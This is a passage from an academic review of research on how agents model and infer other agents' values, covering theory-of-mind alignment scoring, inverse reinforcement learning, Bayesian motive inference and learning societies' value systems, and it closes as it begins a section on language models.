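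Montes and Carles Sierra first used this measure from a system designer's standpoint. They simulated a society that collects and redistributes taxes, and had a program search for the tax rules that scored best on a chosen value. They also measured how well rules tuned for one value served another. In the thesis, a single agent does the calculation itself and can then repeat it from another agent's viewpoint.

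### Two accounts of how people understand each other

Philosophers and psychologists explain theory of mind in two main ways. According to theory-theory, people know a body of general rules about minds, much like an informal scientific theory, and apply them to particular cases. Someone who knows that hungry people look for food can predict that a hungry colleague will go to the canteen. According to simulation-theory, people imagine being in the other person's position and see what they themselves would think or do. They predict the colleague's trip to the canteen by imagining being hungry.

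In 2009, Harbers and colleagues, whose work Montes reviews, built a theory-based agent and a simulating agent for virtual training. Both stored the beliefs, rules and goals of other agents. The theory-based agent also needed explicit rules for how other agents turn these into plans, while the simulating agent ran them through its own reasoner. This made the simulating agent lighter and its code easier to reuse, but such an agent will predict badly when the other agent reasons differently. *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents* (2014) describes an agent for simulated job interviews that combines the two approaches. The agent reasons about the other person with commonsense rules and also runs the mental states it attributes to them through its own inference engine.

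### How TomAbd takes another agent's place

*Combining Theory of Mind and Abductive Reasoning in Agent-Oriented Programming* (Montes, Luck and colleagues, 2024) presents TomAbd, a BDI agent that leans towards simulation. Its beliefs form a logic program, a collection of facts and if-then rules. Some rules have conclusions of the form "agent *j* believes *φ*". In a card game, one such rule might be that a player knows the colour of any card lying face up.

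To adopt the viewpoint of *j*, agent *i* first saves a copy of its own program, *Tᵢ*. It then uses the rules to collect everything it thinks *j* believes, and puts this in place of its own beliefs:

*Tᵢⱼ = all φ such that Tᵢ implies "j believes φ"*

It can then repeat the step to estimate what *j* thinks *k* believes, and so on to any order. It builds each estimate when it needs one, so it does not have to store a separate model for every chain of agents.

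After switching viewpoints, the agent tries to explain what *j* just did. It uses abduction, which means inferring *φ* as a possible explanation from the rule "if *φ*, then *ψ*" and the observation *ψ*. In TomAbd, the agent looks for missing beliefs that would make the action follow from the rules it thinks *j* acts on. It discards explanations that contradict what it knows or add nothing to it. It then checks the rest again from the observer's viewpoint and can add them to its own beliefs.

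The test case was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and build a stack of each colour, from 1 to 5. Suppose the red stack has reached 3 and one player uses a scarce hint to tell another which of her cards is red. If he gives such hints only for cards she can play next, she can infer that he saw the red 4. Teams that reasoned this way scored higher than teams that did not.

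Here the agent works out a fact about the cards, and the programmer supplies the rules it attributes to the other player. The agent does not discover what the other player values. But Montes regards values as a kind of belief, and so applies the same switch of viewpoint to them.

### Alignment from someone else's viewpoint

Let *N* be a set of norms, *v* a value and *P* a viewpoint. The alignment of *N* with *v*, as seen from *P*, is

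*Algn(N, v, P) = Σ Pr(z) × fᵥᴾ(z)*

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *z*. *Pr(z)* is the probability of an outcome under those norms, and *fᵥᴾ(z)* is the score that the semantics function for *v* gives it from viewpoint *P*. If *P* is Alice, the formula gives her own opinion of the norms. If *P* is Alice and then Bob, it gives Alice's estimate of Bob's opinion. Adding Alice again at the end gives what Alice thinks Bob thinks her opinion is.

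Suppose that Alice wants to know how a proposed rule looks to Bob. Her program works as follows:

1. It adds the proposed rule to the existing ones with a higher priority, so that the new rule wins wherever they conflict.
2. It turns the rules into a game tree, which shows every sequence of moves the agents could make and the outcome at the end of each.
3. It gives each agent a payoff for each outcome. Payoffs are material rewards and do not include the agents' values.
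4. It predicts how the agents will play. By default, it looks for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its moves at any point in the game, given what the others do.
5. It multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the probability of each outcome.
6. For each outcome, it loads the facts into Alice's beliefs, saves a copy, and replaces the beliefs with those she attributes to Bob.
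7. It applies the semantics function she attributes to Bob, multiplies the score by the probability of the outcome, and adds the result to the total.
8. It restores Alice's beliefs and goes on to the next outcome.

Alice takes Bob's viewpoint only at steps 6 and 7, to work out how he would feel about what happens. By then she has already settled what will happen and how likely it is. The calculation uses TomAbd's switch of viewpoint but not its abduction, so nothing Bob does during the game changes Alice's idea of his values.

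Montes weights each outcome only by its probability. A more cautious version could give extra weight to very bad outcomes, so that a small risk of disaster would count more heavily against a rule.

### Different information and different meanings

Switching to the other agent's viewpoint can change the score, because that agent may either know different facts or mean something different by the value.

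Equality is an example of both. Alice measures it as 1 − 2*G*, where *G* is the Gini index. The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and it approaches 1 in a large group when one person has everything. Alice believes Bob measures equality by dividing the smallest amount by the largest, doubling the result and subtracting 1.

Suppose Alice fishes a spot worth 10 but loses 2 getting there, which leaves her with 8, and Bob has 5. Alice thinks Bob doesn't know about her loss and believes she has 10. Her program could score this outcome in four ways.

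| Meaning of equality | With Alice's information (8 and 5) | With Bob's supposed information (10 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Smallest divided by largest | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Alice's own score is 0.77, and her estimate of Bob's is 0.00. Most of the difference arises because the two scores use different meanings of the value. With Alice's meaning, Bob's lack of information would lower the score by only 0.10.

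Some of the difference comes only from how the scores are scaled, though. When two people share an amount, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.5, so Alice's score never drops below 0, even if one person gets everything, while Bob's drops to -1. Alice and Bob could be equally unhappy about an outcome and still have quite different scores, so comparing or adding their scores is risky.

### The two fishers

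Montes applies the method to Alice and Bob, who compete for fishing spots, some of them better than others. There are three possible sets of rules:

- Under the default rules, anyone can fish anywhere, and the two may fight over a spot.
- Under the race rule, whoever reaches a spot first has the right to fish there.
- Under the announcement rule, Alice names a spot in advance and has the right to it if she then goes there.

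Alice judges the rules by five values. She defines equality as above. Achievement is her catch as a share of the best possible catch. Power is +1 if she wins a fight or race and -1 if she loses. Benevolence is +1 if no fight or race takes place and -1 if one does. When she announces a spot, conformity is +1 if she goes there and -1 if she goes elsewhere.

She assumes that Bob understands power, benevolence and conformity as she does. But she thinks he uses his own measure of equality and judges achievement by comparing his catch with hers. If he catches *d* more than she does, his achievement score is (2 ÷ π) × arctan(*d*). The score is 0 when they catch the same amount, 0.5 when he is ahead by 1, and close to 1 when he is far ahead.

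| Value | Alice: default | Alice: race | Alice: announcement | Bob, as Alice estimates: default | Bob: race | Bob: announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.84 | -0.51 | -0.15 | 0.00 |
| Achievement | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.19 | -0.87 |
| Power | 0.13 | -0.24 | 0.00 | -0.13 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Benevolence | -0.02 | -1.00 | 1.00 | -0.02 | -1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
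| Total | 1.09 | 0.09 | 3.84 | -0.57 | -0.73 | 0.13 |

The benevolence scores show how often Alice and Bob clash. The score is -0.02 under the default rules, which means they fight about 51 per cent of the time, and -1 under the race rule, which means they always race. Bob wins most of those races, so the race rule gives him his best score for power. Under the announcement rule they never clash, but Alice always gets the better spot.

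Alice strongly prefers the announcement rule. The choice is less obvious from Bob's viewpoint, because every change of rules makes him worse off on at least one value. So Alice adds up his scores, concludes that he also likes the announcement rule best, and would propose it. An agent that considered only its own values would have made the same proposal, but taking Bob's viewpoint gives Alice a reason to expect that he will agree.

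In the table, Alice's equality score of 0.84 under the announcement rule looks wrong. The two achievement scores and Bob's equality score together imply that Alice catches about 10 and Bob about 5, and for those catches Alice's equality formula gives 0.67. Correcting the score would lower her total to 3.67 but would not change the ranking.

### If Bob cares more about achievement

By adding up the scores, Montes gives every value the same weight and notes that Alice could weight them differently. The thesis does not work out what other weights would do, but the table contains the numbers needed. Let Bob's weight on achievement be *w*, and leave the other four weights at 1. His totals are then:

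- default rules: 0.09*w* − 0.66
- race rule: 0.19*w* − 0.92
- announcement rule: 1 − 0.87*w*

The default rules replace Alice's announcement rule as Bob's best option when 0.96*w* is more than 1.66, which means that achievement matters to him more than about 1.73 times as much as each of his other values. When *w* is above 2.6, his best option is the race rule.

| Bob's weight on achievement | Default | Race | Announcement |
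|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.57 | -0.73 | 0.13 |
| 2 | -0.48 | -0.54 | -0.74 |
| 3 | -0.39 | -0.35 | -1.61 |

With a weight of 1.73, achievement accounts for 30 per cent of Bob's total weight instead of 20 per cent, which is not extreme. Alice could easily make an error of that size about someone she has just met.

The error would also lose Alice the deal. If the two fail to agree, the default rules stay in force, so Bob should refuse any rules he likes less than those. Above a weight of 1.73, he should refuse the announcement rule. Above 2.6, he would accept the race rule, but Alice prefers the default rules to it. If these three sets of rules are the only options, the two cannot agree on a replacement for the default rules.

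A better model of Bob would help Alice find a different offer. In an earlier version of the game, chance decided who made the announcement. Suppose they go back to this rule and Bob behaves as Alice does when his turn comes. He would then be 5 ahead half the time and 5 behind the other half, so his expected score for achievement would be 0 and his total would be 1.5. For Bob, this beats all three original options at any weight on achievement between 1 and 12. Alice's total would be about 3, compared with 1.09 under the default rules. If Alice believed that Bob already liked her first proposal, she would have no reason to look for this one.

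Mistaking what a value means to another agent can matter even more than mistaking how much weight the agent gives it. Suppose that Bob, like Alice, judged achievement by his own catch alone. His score under the announcement rule would be 0.5 instead of -0.87. Even if the default rules gave him a perfect score for achievement, he would still prefer the announcement rule unless his weight on achievement were above 3.3.

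### What Alice does not work out for herself

The programmer specifies everything that makes Bob's viewpoint different from Alice's, both the formulas she attributes to him and the rule that he ignores her travel costs. The method shows what follows from a model of someone's values but does not supply or update the model, so Alice's idea of Bob would stay the same even if he turned down ten proposals in a row. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues are among those who try to learn value systems from data instead.

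Alice also assigns the game's payoffs and chooses the method for predicting play, and she never considers that Bob might see either differently. The program could let her consider his view if she had a separate version of each for him, but Montes notes that this would require much more information.

Another problem is that the payoffs are material rewards, so the values the agents use to judge outcomes do not influence how they play. Alice believes that Bob dislikes fights, yet she predicts his moves as though he cared only about his catch. If his dislike kept him away from fights, fights would happen less than 51 per cent of the time under the default rules, and both agents' scores for those rules would change. Montes leaves the effect of values on actions to later work. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's agents do act on their own values, but they do not represent anyone else's.

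Alice and Bob don't negotiate, either. Montes provides a way to evaluate proposals but no strategy for making them, responding to them or making concessions. Alice can only compare the three sets of rules she is given. The fishing example shows that the calculation works, but because the agents never reach an agreement, it doesn't show that using the calculation leads to better ones.

Researchers have since tried parts of this with language models. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents choose actions by a formula that includes Schwartz's ten values and a penalty for going against the beliefs they attribute to others. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small language models to predict how the other party will respond in a negotiation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025)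 suggests that such negotiators could commit to acting on certain values instead of revealing a utility function or their source code. This commitment would cover situations that neither side had foreseen, and each agent could search for options that serve the values of both. Whether such commitments can guarantee cooperation is still an open question.

### Multi-agent systems as a frame for value alignment

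Value alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Tzeng and Dignum argue that researchers should study it as a problem about many agents, because aligning one system with one fixed set of values cannot deal with disagreement between people, which is normal even within a single community.

Tzeng and Dignum use the example of a plan for a city's land. Planners, developers, campaigners and residents want different things for the environment, the economy and social equality. They see a first draft, explain what matters to them and negotiate changes, and the planner revises the draft. Tzeng and Dignum want AI systems to model this kind of exchange and help resolve the conflicts.

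Each group could use Montes's formula to score a draft from every other group's viewpoint, but this would take a lot of work. With four groups and five values, each agent would need 15 semantics functions for the other three groups, on top of its own five. Someone would still have to decide how much each group's opinion counts, which Tzeng and Dignum regard as a question of ethics and social choice that no optimisation method can settle alone.

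They also argue that alignment has to take time into account. A person who cares about the environment may drive to work in a storm and make up for it by leaving the car at home at the weekend. An employee who values openness may temporarily withhold information from a client because a manager asks them to during a negotiation. An agent that judged either person by that one choice would misjudge their values. People's values also change over the years, so a model like Alice's needs regular revision even if it starts out correct.

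Tzeng and Dignum support their position with examples like these but do not test it. They accept that it has limits, since a robot vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm in a factory can do its job without considering anyone's values.

### From written formulas to learned ones

Montes's work is part of a wider programme at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona. Osman, who co-supervised the thesis, organises the programme around the three parts of value awareness. The work on viewpoints belongs to the part on abiding by people's values, and Osman says it could eventually help agents negotiate. Research on explaining behaviour in terms of values is still underdeveloped.

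Much of the programme deals with what a value means in a particular setting. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno start from the lack of a basic computational model of values and arrange values in a hierarchy, from abstract ideas down to properties a program can check. Two agents can use such a hierarchy to find where their ideas of fairness differ, as Alice's and Bob's do.

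Osman also describes practical projects. In one, researchers simulate social policies and find that those which discriminate against the poor increase inequality. Another uses simulations to train firefighters, and is meant to bring recruits' values closer to those of their fire department. Here the person has to move towards the system's values, which is the opposite of the adjustment Montes has in mind.

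A project with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona tries to replace handwritten formulas for four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy, and justice. The researchers are collecting cases that describe a patient's condition, the action taken, and the patient's condition afterwards. Doctors mark whether the action promoted each principle, went against it, or made no difference. A program will then search for the formulas that best match the doctors' answers. These formulas would serve the same purpose as the ones Alice attributes to Bob, but they would be based on answers from the people whose values they describe.

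## The view that values should be inferred from behaviour

In Montes's fishing game, Alice learns nothing from Bob's refusals, because a programmer has fixed her idea of what he values. Other researchers want an agent to treat every choice it sees as evidence of the chooser's values, which they regard as hidden causes of choice. Alice cannot see how much Bob cares about his catch, but it affects which rules he accepts. If she knows how values lead to choices, she can infer his values from his choices.

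Asking people about their values would be simpler than inferring them from behaviour, but people often give incomplete or hypothetical answers, and these do not match what they do in real life (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023, *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*).

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The program then learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes an agent's behaviour and estimates the reward that the agent is pursuing.

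The program needs a model of the agent's surroundings, usually a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In a road network, for example, each stretch of road can be a state and each turn an action. A common method for estimating a driver's value weights from the driver's routes works like this:

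1. The program guesses the weights.
2. It works out how a driver with those weights would behave, allowing for some randomness.
3. It calculates how often that driver would make each turn on each stretch of road.
4. It compares these figures with the real driver's and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the difference stops shrinking.

The method produces one set of weights, but Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

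### Updating beliefs about another agent's values

Bayesian theory of mind keeps several explanations open and gives each a probability. The observer starts with a prior, which is how likely it thinks each set of value weights is before it sees any choices. It also needs a model of noisy choice, because people sometimes pick an option that serves their values less well. This model gives the probability that someone with certain weights would make a certain choice. After each choice, the observer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

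*P(weights | choice) = P(choice | weights) × P(weights) ÷ P(choice)*

*P(choice)* is the average probability of the choice over all the sets of weights, each counted according to its prior.

Suppose that the scheduling proposer does not know the responder's weights. It considers two hypotheses equally likely: the responder gives privacy either 0.7 or 0.2, and speed the rest. It then sees the responder pick option B (free slots only) over option A (the full calendar). With a privacy weight of 0.7, the responder scores B at 0.47 and A at -0.40, so B is ahead by 0.87. With a weight of 0.2, the scores are 0.42 and 0.60, so B is behind by 0.18. A logistic rule turns these differences into probabilities:

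*P(B over A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (score(B) − score(A))))*

The sensitivity *k* says how reliably the responder picks the option it scores higher. At 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it almost never makes a mistake. With a sensitivity of 3, a responder with a privacy weight of 0.7 picks B with probability 0.93, and one with a weight of 0.2 does so with probability 0.37. The probability of the privacy-minded hypothesis therefore rises from 0.5 to

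*(0.5 × 0.93) ÷ (0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.37) = 0.72*

A second such choice raises it to about 0.865. Each choice of B over A multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

These beliefs can change what the proposer offers. If the responder uses the same noisy rule to choose between accepting an offer and refusing it, with refusal worth 0, the proposer multiplies its own score for each option by the chance that the responder accepts, averaged over the two hypotheses.

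| Choices of B over A so far | Probability that the responder is privacy-minded | Expected score of A | Expected score of B | Expected score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

At first the proposer would offer C, one week's calendar. After two observations it would offer B instead, though it has never seen the responder react to C.

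The result depends on the sensitivity the proposer assumes. The first choice raises the probability to only 0.61 with a sensitivity of 1, but to 0.88 with a sensitivity of 10. A proposer that overestimates the responder's consistency will become confident too quickly.

The proposer's conclusion also depends on which hypotheses it considers. A responder with a privacy weight of 0.45 would pick B about 74 per cent of the time. Since 0.45 is not among these hypotheses, the proposer would eventually become almost certain that the weight is 0.7. A finer grid of hypotheses avoids this error but requires more calculation.

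### Wanting to help, harm or be fair

The scheduling agents judge a calendar by speed and privacy. People also have values that concern other people, such as wanting to help someone or to see a fair division. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis study how people infer these values. Their Utility Bayesian Model applies the update to a continuous range of motives.

They use a very simple game, in which a chooser picks one of two options. Each option gives a number of points to the chooser and a number to another player, who can do nothing about it. The chooser therefore has no need to bargain or fear revenge within the game. The model explains the choice by four motives:

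- Self-interest is the weight on the chooser's own points.
- Altruism is the weight on the other player's points. A negative weight means that the chooser wants the other to lose.
- Envy is a dislike of having less than the other player.
- Guilt is a dislike of having more.

Let *x* and *y* be what the chooser and the other player get from an option, and let *x′* and *y′* be what they would get from the alternative. The formula that fitted people best gives the option a utility of

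*U = s(x − x′)ᵃ + h(y − y′)ᵇ − e × max(y − x, 0)ᶜ − g × max(x − y, 0)ᶜ*

Here *s*, *h*, *e* and *g* are the weights on self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* let a motive grow faster or slower than the points do. An eighth parameter, temperature, sets how random the choices are and is the inverse of the sensitivity in the scheduling example.

A single choice is rarely enough to identify a motive. Suppose a player chooses 3 points each over 4 for herself and 1 for the other player. If her self-interest and all the exponents are 1, either altruism above 0.5 or guilt above about 0.67 is enough to explain her choice. A second choice, between 2 points for herself and 5 for the other player or 3 each, can separate the two motives. She gives up a point again if she is altruistic enough and feels no envy, but keeps the equal split if only guilt moved her the first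 time, because neither option puts her ahead. To separate motives in this way, Stanley and colleagues drew all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games.

### Testing the model on simulated players and people

Stanley and colleagues began with 945 simulated pairs, using only self-interest and altruism. After 24 rounds, the observers' estimates of altruism had a correlation of 0.89 with the true levels, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was higher for consistent choosers (0.93 to 0.95) than for erratic ones (0.80 to 0.84). Observers who started out very sure of their beliefs learned more slowly.

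In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer characters make choices and predicted what each would do next. The characters were utilitarian (weights of 1 on their own points and 1 on the other's), selfish (1 and 0), competitive (1 and -1) and masochistic (-1 and 0). Stanley and colleagues compared several models of how participants made their predictions. A lower error score in the table means that a model gave a higher probability to the participants' predictions.

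| Model | Error score |
|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 |
| Best of more than 15,000 sets of character types | About 8,470 |
| Initial beliefs only, no learning | 10,684 |
| Last choice only, no memory | 12,058 |
| Chance, as reported | 13,272 |
| Two types, good and evil | 14,640 |
| Three types: altruistic, selfish and competitive | 16,905 |
| The true mix of characters, known from the start | 17,381 |

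The result suggests that people combine what they already believe with what they see, and that they judge motives by degree instead of sorting others into a few types. The last three rows are weak evidence for this, because those models had fixed starting beliefs, while the Utility Bayesian Model's were fitted to each participant. The best of the 15,000 sets is a fairer comparison, because its starting beliefs were also fitted.

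The paper's chance score of 13,272 is puzzling. The participants made 160 predictions each, or 13,280 in all, and by the paper's formula a model that gave every prediction a probability of one half would score about 9,200. The models without learning or memory do worse than that, and the best set of types does only slightly better. The Utility Bayesian Model still does clearly better. Its score corresponds to a typical probability of about 65 per cent for the answer a participant gave.

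In the second experiment, 73 students played in groups of four to eight and took turns choosing and predicting. This let Stanley and colleagues estimate both each student's own motives and the motives that student expected in others. To check the estimates, they simulated 73 choosers who played 60 games each and measured how well the method recovered the choosers' true weights.

| Motive | Choosers' average weight | Average weight predictors expected at first | Correlation between true and recovered weights |
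|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | -0.04 | 0.60 |

The students expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but on average the choosers minded being ahead more. The students' own motives barely correlated with those they expected in others, so there is no sign that they assumed others were like themselves. With 73 people, though, an effect would have to be fairly large to show up.

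A third of the choosers gave the other player's points a negative weight. Some may have been punishing people they expected to meet again. The points were also not worth money, since the students took part for course credit. Among 30 choosers who gave both players' points positive weights, the ratio of self-interest to altruism averaged about nine to one, though a few extreme ratios can inflate such an average. Self-interest averaged 75.5 per cent of the two weights combined, which is closer to three to one.

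Stanley and colleagues picked the seven-parameter formula from 526 candidates, using a score that penalises extra parameters. None of six well-known formulas from economics and psychology ranked higher than 255th. But adding parameters makes each person's weights harder to estimate. The average correlation between true and recovered parameters fell from 0.89 with two parameters to 0.63 with seven and 0.44 with nine. When Stanley and colleagues allowed a second formula, which measures payoffs against the midpoint of 3, it fitted 37 of the 73 students better.

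The comparison of formulas also left out learning by treating each student's beliefs about others as fixed. The evidence that people update their beliefs in a Bayesian way comes from the first experiment, which covered only self-interest and altruism. It is still unknown whether people track envy and guilt in the same way.

### Learning what a value means and how much it weighs

Unlike points, which are already numbers, professionalism has no ready-made measure that a program observing a firefighter could use. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore have their program first learn what each value means in a setting, and then how much weight each agent gives it.

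To learn what a value means, the program uses preference-based reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward from comparisons. An expert compares two courses of action on a single value, such as professionalism, and indicates how much better one is. Observed behaviour would be less informative. If the most professional firefighter always chooses action *a* over *b* and *c*, an observer never learns which of *b* and *c* is more professional.

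If *A(τ)* and *A(τ′)* are the scores of two courses of action on a value, the strength of the comparison is

*y = e^A(τ) ÷ (e^A(τ) + e^A(τ′))*

Equal scores give a strength of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. The program adjusts a neural network until its scores reproduce these strengths. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the comparisons link all the courses of action in the data, directly or through others, a perfect fit gives the true scores plus a constant, which does not affect any ranking.

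The program needs the strength of each comparison because a large advantage on one value can outweigh a small disadvantage on a more important one. In the paper's example, a short route through the city scores -1.8 on efficiency and -2.0 on sustainability, while a motorway route scores -2.1 and -1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals -5.6 and the motorway -5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is less efficient. This choice shows only that efficiency has less than about 73 per cent of the total weight the driver gives to the two values, but an observer might wrongly conclude that the driver cares more about sustainability.

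Once the program has learned the meanings, it finds the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, using the five steps above. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both parts in two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism against proximity (saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger). In the other, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai. They care about sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (avoiding fast roads) and efficiency (short travel times).

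| Measure | Firefighters | Shanghai roads |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to learn each value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Preferences reproduced with learned meanings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Preferences reproduced with learned meanings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

The program recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002 but did less well with some drivers. One driver's true weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. On these roads, fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together, so different weights lead to the same routes. The error makes no difference there, but if the city opened a fast road that took a lot of fuel to drive, the program might wrongly predict that this driver would avoid it.

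The test conditions favour the method. The simulated agents behave exactly as the theory assumes, by adding up weighted values, and the program learned their weights from the exact probabilities of their actions. A real observer would have only a limited sample of behaviour. The tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they still need suitable real data on sequences of decisions.

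### Learning the value systems of a society

Estimating every person's weights separately takes a lot of data, and many people have similar values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a program that sorts agents into groups and learns one set of weights for each. It works as follows:

1. Each agent compares pairs of behaviours, once by each value and once overall.
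2. The program puts each agent in the group whose weights best reproduce its overall comparisons.
3. It adjusts the groups' weights, and the meanings of the values that all the groups share, to fit the comparisons better.
4. It learns how an agent with each group's weights would behave, asks some of the agents to compare examples of that behaviour, and returns to step 2.

The fourth step matters because a program trained only on comparisons of poor or random behaviour may misjudge the behaviour that agents actually choose.

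The researchers tested the program on a smaller version of the firefighter simulation and on a simulated car that has to reach its destination (achievement), protect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumps (comfort). They compared the program with an existing method that also learns from comparisons but was not designed to find groups.

| Measure | Firefighters: new method | Firefighters: existing method | Car: new method | Car: existing method |
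|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' overall preferences reproduced | 96.8% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Comparisons by professionalism reproduced | 96.7% | 86.3% | – | – |
| Comparisons by proximity reproduced | 95.1% | 92.0% | – | – |
| Comparisons by achievement reproduced | – | – | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Comparisons by safety reproduced | – | – | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| Comparisons by comfort reproduced | – | – | 74.8% | 64.9% |

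The new method improves on the existing one mainly in learning what the values mean. In the car simulation, it is only slightly better at reproducing overall preferences but much better on safety and comfort. It reproduces about nine in ten overall preferences but still gets a quarter of the comfort comparisons wrong. A program can therefore predict agents' preferences fairly well and still misrepresent one of their values.

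The 15 simulated firefighters had five value systems, and the program found four or five groups. The 28 car agents had 14 value systems, but the program found only four to six groups, because it balances accuracy against keeping the groups few and clearly different. It sometimes found two groups with different preferences but the same best behaviour, so an observer could not have told those groups apart from behaviour alone.

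### Identifying, estimating and aggregating values

In all these studies, researchers chose the list of possible values or motives in advance. Liscio and colleagues treat choosing the list as the first of three steps in value inference.

Researchers need to identify the values that matter in the setting, because general lists such as Schwartz's contain values that are irrelevant to a given decision. Liscio and colleagues want the people concerned to help draw up the list, and want it to be updated over time. Researchers can find candidate values by interviewing people or analysing what they write.

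An agent estimating a person's value system needs to consider the setting, because people's priorities change with it. Someone who usually puts freedom before safety may do the opposite in a pandemic. The same action can also serve different values, so Liscio and colleagues want to combine people's actions with the reasons they give for them. They cite a method that does this and gives priority to the values expressed in the reasons. Other researchers use language models to identify values directly from text.

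The result of aggregating people's value systems depends on what counts as a good compromise. Suppose three people give privacy weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The utilitarian compromise, which minimises the total distance from everyone, is 0.3. The egalitarian compromise, which minimises the distance from the furthest person, is 0.55. If the third person exaggerates and claims a weight of 1, the egalitarian compromise moves to 0.6 and the utilitarian one stays at 0.3. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can have this effect. They also suggest looking for several compromises when people fall into distinct groups, since a single one may represent nobody.

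Mistakes can carry over from one step to the next. In one example, officials consult the public online about COVID-19 rules, and a program estimates that a participant called Amber has very different values from the group. The list of values may lack one that matters to her, the program may have inferred the wrong values from her behaviour, or the method of aggregation may be flawed. An agent working for Amber could ask why she supported a particular proposal and use her answer to find the error.

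Liscio and colleagues do not think machine learning from behaviour is enough, because people are often unaware of how they rank their values, and some values may never show in what they do. They therefore propose that the three steps include time for people to reflect and to talk with others who disagree. They accept that this could change the values the program estimates, because they expect values to develop through discussion. Their paper is a proposal and does not test whether reflection makes the estimates more accurate.

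### Emotions as evidence

People also reveal what they care about through their feelings, including about events they did not choose. Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023) propose a way for an agent to use this evidence in *What Do You Care About*. They rely on a psychological theory in which emotions result from judging events by one's own standards. In their logic, agent *i* feels joy about action *a* and value *v* under this condition:

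*joyᵢ(a, v) = Bᵢ(v is true now and was false before a) and Valᵢ(v)*

The agent's joy means that it believes the action made *v* true and that *v* is one of its values. An observer who knows what the joy is about can infer both the belief and the value.

The observer often sees an emotion without knowing what it is about. Suppose a robot's user drops a cup of coffee and looks upset. The user might care about the cup or about the coffee. Later the user drops an empty cup and doesn't mind, so the robot concludes that the user cared about the coffee.

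The robot reaches this conclusion using Dung's model of argumentation, which Bench-Capon's value-based framework extends. The first accident produces two arguments, one that the user values the cup and one that the user values the coffee. They attack each other, so the robot accepts neither. The second accident produces a blocking argument, which attacks the one for the cup. Nothing attacks the blocking argument, so it defeats the argument for the cup, and the robot can accept the one for the coffee. Further observations can add arguments that overturn this conclusion.

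A Bayesian observer would be more cautious. One calm reaction would lower the probability that the user cares about cups, but not to zero, because the user may have been in a better mood the second time or the empty cup may have been a cheaper one. The argumentation method also assumes that each emotion concerns only one value, though a person can mind losing both the cup and the coffee.

Luo and colleagues did not test the method on people. Their "values" are closer to goals or desires, because each is a simple fact that an action can make true or false, such as having coffee. To infer a value such as privacy, the robot would need to know which facts matter to privacy. The method can show that someone holds a value but not how important it is to them, a question they leave for later work.

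## The view that language models can read values without an explicit value model

Unlike Luo and colleagues' robot, a language model (a program trained to predict text) may not need to be told which facts matter to privacy. Its training text contains many examples of people explaining their own choices and criticising other people's. A model can connect the remark "I'd rather my manager didn't see my appointments" with privacy and predict that the speaker will refuse to share a calendar. Nobody first has to write a formula for privacy, as Montes does, or collect thousands of comparisons, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do.

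The evidence for this view comes from three tasks: labelling the values in a text, predicting what a particular person or agent will choose, and using such a prediction to decide what to do. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. A model might correctly label a speech as appealing to tradition but wrongly predict how the speaker will vote, because the speaker only wanted to please the audience. A model that correctly predicts the vote may still fail to identify what offer would change it.

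### Labelling the values in a text

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) uses a simple form of the first task. A model reads a short text and ranks the three of Schwartz's ten values that the text expresses most clearly, setting aside its own preference or approval. It gets the names of the values but no definitions or examples, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

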